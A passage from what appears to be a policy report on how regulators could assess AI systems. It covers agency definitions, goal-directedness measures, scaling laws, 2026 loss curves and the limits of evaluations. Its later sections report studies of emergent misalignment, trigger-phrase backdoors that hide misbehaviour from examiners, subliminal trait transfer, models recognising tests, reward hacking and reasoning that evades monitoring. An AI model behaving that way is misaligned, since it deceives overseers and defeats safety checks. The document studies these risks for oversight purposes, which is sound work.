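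After seeing 40 symbols, this program could take about 5 × 10^24 steps to make its next prediction, more than ten times the number of operations used to train GPT-3. An inspector who judged the program by the length of its code would dismiss it as a toy, and would be right about how it performs on any existing computer. But like Karpathy's training programs, its power depends on how much computation it gets.

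A theorem in the same paper shows that powerful predictors must be complex, which seems to point the other way. For any predictor p, we can generate a sequence by running p at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction, so that p is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than p, because it is p plus an instruction to flip the answer. If p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, this sequence must have a complexity above n, so p must be at least about n bits long. The theorem holds even if p has unlimited time and data.

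The two results are compatible because the sequences that require complex predictors take an extremely long time to generate. An inspector can therefore learn little about practical systems from the theorem. Even when a good predictor must be complex, the complexity can be in the trained weights instead of the training code.

Legg also proved that mathematicians cannot identify the most powerful predictors. A program that can learn every sequence of up to n bits of complexity must itself be complex. But if a proof existed that some program could do this, a short program could find it by searching through all possible proofs, and the search program would then be a short description of the predictor. For large enough n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimated that the limit is around n = 1,000, and concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point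 become mainly experimental. The same limits apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which have to predict rewards.

### Agents and devices

Some regulatory proposals, such as the one to prohibit long-term planning agents, would restrict a kind of agent instead of a level of intelligence. These proposals need a definition of "agent", and the law has no suitable one. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that computer scientists use the term differently from lawyers and economists.

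Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that one can explain a system either by its mechanism or by its beliefs and goals. They call a system a device if the first kind of explanation works better and an agent if the second does. Their test calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under each kind of description, averaged over all the descriptions of that kind. With equal starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

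P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

where M(agent) and M(device) are the two averages. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" tries its test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device is a table that gives the triangle's next move based on its last move and the contents of the next cell. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation.

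For this test, an examiner needs only a record of behaviour, a model of the surroundings and a list of possible goals. The result can depend on the list. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The test classed it as an agent if the examiner allowed for changes of goal, and as a device if not. A regulator who left a system's real goal off the list could also mistake an agent for a device, and nobody knows what a complete list would contain for a language model.

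### Changing the world and watching for a reaction

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that a record of behaviour can't distinguish purpose from accident. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not trying to stop the water. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider.

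Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. A mouse that plans will therefore go right, but nobody could tell it apart from a clockwork mouse that can only go right by watching them.

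The examiner changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and runs enough trials for a mouse to learn this. Going right then succeeds with probability 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70. The planner switches to the left and the clockwork mouse keeps going right, so only the planner counts as an agent. The examiner can also find out the planner's goal. The planner adapts to changes in the ice as long as its position affects whether it gets the cheese, but stops adapting if the examiner breaks that connection. This shows that its position was only a means to the cheese.

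A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count a reinforcement learning policy together with its training process as an agent, but usually not the policy alone, because its weights no longer change.

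This is awkward for a regulator, because companies deploy the trained policy. Language models make the distinction even less clear, because a model with fixed weights can change its plan when the prompt describes a change in the situation. The result would then depend on what the examiner put in the prompt and whether the model interpreted it correctly.

The test also requires far more access than the previous one. The examiner has to alter how the world responds to the system, make sure the system can learn about the change, and repeat this for every variable that might matter. If the policy learns only in training, the examiner has to train it again. The proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that they respond optimally to each change. The method also fails in some cases. For example, it merges a robot and a human with the same goal into one agent. Kenton and colleagues worked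 through small diagrams, not deployed systems. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition for current AI agents, which gives researchers a shared vocabulary but does not make the experiments easier.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Both of these tests ask whether something is an agent at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure the degree to which a system pursues a goal, by how well the goal predicts what the system does. For each possible level of success at the goal, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible. They then choose the level that best predicts the system's actual decisions:

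MEG = max over β of the expected sum of [log π_β(d) − log(1/m)]

Here d is a decision, m is the number of available options, and π_β(d) is the probability of d under the model of goal-seeking behaviour. β sets how reliably the modelled agent picks the better option, and at β = 0 it chooses at random. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

For a mouse that goes towards visible cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score because avoidance is just as predictable.

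The largest environment MacDermott and colleagues tried was a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero. The score for the true goal also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence of effort. An examiner must be able to run other policies in the same environment to calculate the score, and the calculation may become impractical for large systems.

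It would be hard to write a threshold for this score into law. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a system's score depends partly on how long the examiner watches it. The score also depends on which outcomes the examiner considers. Any system that acts predictably is perfectly directed at its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would reveal very little. A system that pursues something the examiner didn't think to measure may score low, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score does not show that a system has no goal.

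Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent may pursue a goal and still fail because it lacks the ability. The researchers first tested the agent's ability, then altered its environment. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, as did irrelevant features that looked like goals. They also used probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for traces of the goal before and after the agent reasoned. Probing requires access to the model's weights, and the study examines whether an agent pursues a goal that the researchers set, while a regulator would be more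 worried about a goal that nobody set.

### Whether general agents must contain world models

An inspector might do better to look for something that every capable agent must have. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, every such agent must have a world model. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action in each state of the world is to lead to each possible next state.

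The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the state completely and never acts at random. It receives goals made up of up to n steps to achieve in order, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of some transition, then an examiner can work out an estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

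√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In this method, the examiner offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the examiner wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The agent can aim for the door to open either at most k times in 100 presses or more than k times, and its first move reveals which it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome. If the examiner raises k step by step and the agent switches its choice at around 70, its behaviour implies a probability of about 0.7.

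For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, and at most 0.024 if it can handle 1,000. Agents that plan further ahead must therefore contain more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model. The guarantee is weak for rare events, which may matter most for safety. If P = 0.01, the error at 50 steps can be as large as 0.021, about twice P.

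They tested the method in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their world, and to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half.

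The method works without access to the weights, which helps an outside inspector. But it works only on an agent that accepts arbitrary goals, in a world whose states the inspector can list. An agent that succeeds at enough long goals for the method to work has already shown that it is capable. If the method fails, the agent may still have a good world model but plan badly. Finding a world model would not show that the agent is dangerous, since a weather simulator has one too. Richens and colleagues also stress that they have not shown that the agent uses its model to plan. The term "world model" has also become loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things people call world models.

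### Whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like structure

The theorem would also apply to a giant lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and every possible history. The table's entries would contain all the information in a world model, but nothing inside it would predict, search or plan. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, asked more generally whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

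*Behavior versus structure*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, argues that the danger lies in a system's structure. A system that has behaved like an agent in some tests may not do so elsewhere, but one with a general procedure for finding ways to reach its goals will keep finding them in new situations. If agent-like behaviour required such a structure, inspectors could infer more from behavioural tests about untested situations than they can now.

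The lookup table shows that the answer cannot be a simple yes, but it is a strange counterexample. Even for GPT-2, a table covering every full-length input would need vastly more rows than the model has weights. Filling in the table might also require running an agent. The interesting question is therefore about systems of realistic size that arise through training or evolution. John Wentworth took it up in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* in 2022 and offered a bounty for progress. According to the discussion there, a disproof would have to show that nothing basically like the claim is true, since a single counterexample might exploit a detail of the wording.

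Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Nobody has yet stated this precisely enough to prove it. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) reports on a project that was too short to find and prove a theorem. Even with a proof, an inspector would still have to find that structure in a particular network. Richens and colleagues cite studies that found signs of planning inside networks not designed to plan, but they note that the probes used in such work are fitted to one agent in one environment and may need retraining when either changes.

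## Studies that predict abilities and dangerous tendencies from training

Researchers have had more success with prediction than with definitions of intelligence and agency, which have not yet given regulators a practical test for large models. Before a training run starts, researchers can often forecast its loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) quite accurately. If they also knew which abilities a model has at a given loss, a regulator could work out from a training plan what the model would be able to do.

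### Scaling laws

This is the same loss that Karpathy's *microgpt* reduces, averaged over every token in a test text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity. A loss of 0.9 means that the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens had a geometric average of about 41%.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the formula that most researchers now use in 2022:

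L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to several hundred training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or 2.00. A model with 50 billion parameters and 1.05 trillion tokens would have reached 1.96 with the same compute, so GPT-3 was too big for the data it had.

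If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the loss above E falls as a power of the compute. With Hoffmann's numbers, using ten times the compute reduces the loss above E by about 30%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

An outsider would find this harder. Even the two pioneering groups disagreed on the basic question of whether parameters should grow much faster than data (Kaplan's group) or at the same rate (Hoffmann's). Lourie, Cho and colleagues found in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that small models give misleading results unless researchers thoroughly tune the settings of the training program. They fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to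 get an accurate one. Even then, small errors grew when they extrapolated to larger models. An inspector with only a training plan has no trial runs and would have to rely on the developer's.

### From loss to abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities," which larger models have and smaller ones lack. Nobody could therefore have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then their accuracy rose sharply.

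Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is correct. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The score stays near zero and then shoots up, even though the model improved gradually. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked much less sudden. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

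This helps forecasters, who can extrapolate the smooth score and calculate the abrupt one from it. It is less reassuring for regulators, because many real tasks are also all-or-nothing. Malware with one wrong line may not run, so a smooth improvement in the average quality of each line can still suddenly increase what an attacker can do.

In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues gave a reason why forecasts of test scores still failed. On a multiple-choice question, a model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.4, but raises that of one wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.5, its loss on the right answer improves but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how probability shifts among particular wrong answers, which scaling laws for loss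 don't cover.

Some forecasts have worked reasonably well. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses small models to predict a larger model's loss on a specific task, then converts that loss into accuracy. For two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tasks, but the average error across all tasks was 4 points. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

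In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how good a model with a given amount of pretraining compute could become after the best post-training in common use, which is closer to what a regulator would ask. Using thousands of open-weight models, they drew a curve for each of six benchmarks, marking the score that 98% of models at each amount of compute should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 54% on hard mathematics problems. They then checked whether later models stayed below curves drawn from earlier ones. On four of the benchmarks, the share that did was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

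A ceiling is more useful to a regulator than an average. However, Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only within the range of compute that the earlier models had covered, and a regulator would worry most about a model larger than any before it. They also warn that a new training method could raise the ceiling without more compute, and reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' mathematical ability.

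Lourie and colleagues rely on a different regularity, which another group reported in 2025. Models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. If this holds, a developer who has examined one model knows roughly what to expect from another with equal loss. The regularity does not help predict the abilities of a model with a lower loss than anyone has reached, and it does not hold when the data change.

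### Chance, and early signs inside the model

Most studies of scaling train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of each size, differing only in the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: models that had learned a general method and models that had not. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

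The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain them. The researchers found something similar in a language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last layers with random weights 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. When these made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times as large learned the format every time. These results are only suggestive about frontier models, because the researchers reset the last layers instead of training from scratch, and answering in a format is a simple skill. But if frontier models' abilities also depend on luck, even a perfect forecast from a training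 plan could only give the probability that a model will have a given ability.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used public models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The models' developers had trained each size from ten random seeds and saved copies throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, at different points in training but earlier on average than the smaller models.

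The ability appeared when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on when predicting the next one. Components called attention heads determine this. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the ability appeared and imposed them on a copy of the model saved just before, which recovered most of the improvement. An examiner who tested the earlier copy would have seen almost no ability, although the model needed only a small internal change to acquire it.

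If an ability has a known precursor inside the network, researchers can watch for that precursor. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, the ability to recognize a recurring sequence and copy what followed it last time. A model usually first develops an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 tiny models that could learn induction and 15 that could not, because their data contained no repetition or they had too few layers. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training run. The order in which the 30 models developed the precursor almost exactly matched the order in which they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

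Howe then settled on the forecasting rule before testing it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step interval in 10 of 10 models with a different width and in 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. The rule produced no false alarms in the six new models that could not learn induction.

Howe also tried to make the rule fail. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons, the rule raised a false alarm in all 10 models that could never learn induction. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour as well as the precursor eliminated these false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability, so predicting a fixed interval would have failed. Howe instead predicted that the ability would arrive at about 1.19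 times the step at which the alarm sounded, and this was correct for all five models in a further test.

This is one of the few studies that scores its warnings as forecasts and counts false alarms. It covers one simple ability in models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, and Howe lists the obstacles to using the method on larger ones. Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that would worry a regulator. A company also trains a frontier model only once, so it lacks the dozens of copies needed to calibrate the rule and the deliberately handicapped versions needed to measure false alarms. The forecast also requires access to the weights during training, so a regulator could use it to decide when to stop a run but not whether to allow one to start.

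### The loss curves of late 2026

Companies have usually kept the losses of their best models secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure to compare models and inform safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

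Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange between the two companies, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

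Part of the change could come from the measurement. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code as the test text, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The post also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. If one model splits a text into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, a model that predicts the text equally well but splits it into 90 tokens has an average loss of 1.0. thezvi doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and it would be surprising if such problems explained all of it.

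To learn what a fall in loss means for abilities, researchers need a measure of capability that covers many years. Any single benchmark is useful only for a short time, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks into one capability index. Its method resembles item response theory, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the problems. It can compare two models even if nobody tested both on the same benchmarks. Weaknesses in the benchmarks also affect the index, and a model with a low overall score could still be excellent at something dangerous.

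The index sped up while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. thezvi points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Someone who watched only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

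Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set it beside scores on the company's version of the capability index. 机器之心 reports these values:

| Model | Developer | Loss, on the developer's own test data | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
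| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI gave it much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Over a longer period, scores do rise as loss falls, and the models with the lowest losses in the table have the highest scores.

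Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared only in shape, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If the values were comparable, Anthropic's first Claude model of 2023, at 0.313, would be far better than OpenAI's best unreleased model of November 2026, at 0.732. To put every company on one scale, a regulator would need a test text that none of them had trained on and a unit that does not depend on how text is split into tokens, such as loss per character. Even then, models with equal loss could have different abilities because they were trained on different data. The index scores are not perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

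### Loss as an early warning

The case for watching loss is still fairly strong. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that it sums up many abilities in one number and does not reach a maximum as benchmarks do. Developers can use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test, and they can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage Pachocki considers potentially risky. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also considers it a much better guide than training compute, since better methods let developers reach a given loss with less compute, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 FLOP.

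A forecast that new capabilities will appear at a certain loss is more useful if it specifies which capabilities. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, wrote of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People had expected models to improve as loss fell, but nobody had published a forecast that models would begin producing new mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki's own forecast, as overfeed.news summarises it, is that further transformative capabilities will come between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November. If the loss kept falling at METR's recent rate, OpenAI would reach that range in early 2027 without anyone knowing which abilities to prepare for.

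Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* made a broader argument. It begins with a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that people often suspect a fire already, and that an alarm's main use is to make it socially acceptable to react. He thought there would be no comparable signal for AGI, and that even experts may not know how close they are. One of his examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it.

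An agreed level of loss could partly serve as the alarm that Yudkowsky thought was missing. If companies committed in advance to act when a model's loss reached a particular value, nobody would have to be the first to respond to warning signs. The commitment would work even if no one knew which abilities a model would have at that loss. But without a forecast of abilities, the choice of value would be largely arbitrary.

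The most convincing of Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. But Pachocki proposed limits that combine loss with other measurements, so the objection applies mainly to using loss alone.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective, without weakening the final product. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To get a low score on a capability index, it would have to release a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to discover that lie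 than a manipulated loss. This objection seems right, and it is stronger against a legal limit than against a voluntary one between companies that share data in good faith.

Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. If the scoring in reinforcement learning is flawed, training can strengthen behaviour that exploits the flaw. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The models with stronger pretraining did better after the same post-training.

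The evidence is thin because it comes from only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. But OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can also do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors improve too. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of capability after training, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

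### Dangerous tendencies and what the training data reveal

Scaling laws don't predict a model's propensities. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, including text by people who lie and people who don't, so an inspector can't tell from a low loss which of them the model will resemble. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that an inspector would also struggle to tell from the training data.

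Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with code that contains security flaws, without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans or giving advice that could injure the user. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

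They also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause misalignment. Something like the intention implied by the examples mattered. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The trained model seemed normal until a question contained the phrase, so an examiner who did not know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

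An inspector could have found the security flaws in this data, but predicting the result would have been harder. Before publication, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible results without revealing which were real, and the researchers found the real ones highly surprising. A regulator also cannot rely on judging each example separately, because whether the same code was harmful depended on its context.

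Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from training data even when no one could detect the trait by reading the data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

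Dangerous traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned from training on insecure code, and filtered numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for the original model.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't encode the trait in a form that any model could learn. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs also makes the student more like the teacher in general, or at least no less like it, whatever the outputs are about. When the student learns to produce the teacher's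 numbers, its weights shift in the direction that the teacher's weights had moved, and it picks up some of the teacher's other traits.

Companies often train new models on text that their earlier models wrote, so the condition about shared weights can easily hold in practice. A regulator would learn more from records of which model wrote the text, and how that model behaved, than from the text itself. But both experiments used narrow datasets in a final stage of training. A frontier model's training mixes data from many sources, which may dilute the effects, though nobody could confirm this by reading the data.

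Inspectors could look inside the model instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes a finding that certain patterns of internal activity predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment after further training. These patterns correspond to the kind of character the model is playing. As with Howe's forecasts, inspectors would need access to the weights and would have to know which pattern to look for.

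The theory for reinforcement learning is only beginning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers, some of whom are at OpenAI and Anthropic, write that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion, and they have checked the framework on real training runs. It might help a developer find out why a model is becoming more deceptive, but a regulator with only the plan for a run would have nothing to measure.

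## Experiments on whether examiners can find what a finished model can do

Once training has finished, examiners can give the model tasks and watch what it does instead of having to forecast it. If they have the weights, they can also study its internal activity. To test how well these methods work, researchers have planted a property in a model and had other researchers look for it.

### What a test result shows

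*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether better prompts, better tools or more training would turn a failure into a success. A formal proof can't establish an upper bound either, as long as nobody can specify the dangerous ability precisely.

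One example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the model better tools without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A regulator who had read only the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

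Barnett and Thiergart think this problem is more manageable for misuse by people than for AI systems that act on their own. To assess misuse, examiners only have to be better than attackers at getting abilities out of the model. Examiners can have advantages, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model further, but they lose these if the weights become public or are stolen. An agent acting on its own might use abilities that no human examiner found.

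For propensities there is also a statistical problem, even if the tests are good. Suppose examiners put a model in 1,000 situations where it could do something harmful, and it never does. If the true rate of harmful behaviour is p, the probability of such a clean record over n trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

If examiners see no harmful behavior in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, that limit is about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would produce 30,000 harmful events in ten million uses, and a popular chatbot handles ten million requests in well under a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, examiners would need about 30 million clean trials.

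Even this limit holds only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will meet in use. Examiners write their tests in advance, and users do things that nobody thought of. If the model misbehaves only in rare situations that the tests leave out, running more of the same tests won't reveal it. The limit also fails if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

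### How much better elicitation adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed methods for improving a finished model, including better prompts, access to tools, scaffolding, and choosing the best of several answers. Because these methods help with different tasks, they measured each gain by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the methods matched the effect of increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some matched an increase of more than 20-fold. Further training to support the methods typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

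Those figures are three years old, and the gains available today are probably larger. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 suggests this, but it came from much more reinforcement learning than the light training in the survey, so it shows how much a developer can add rather than how much an examiner could find in a few weeks.

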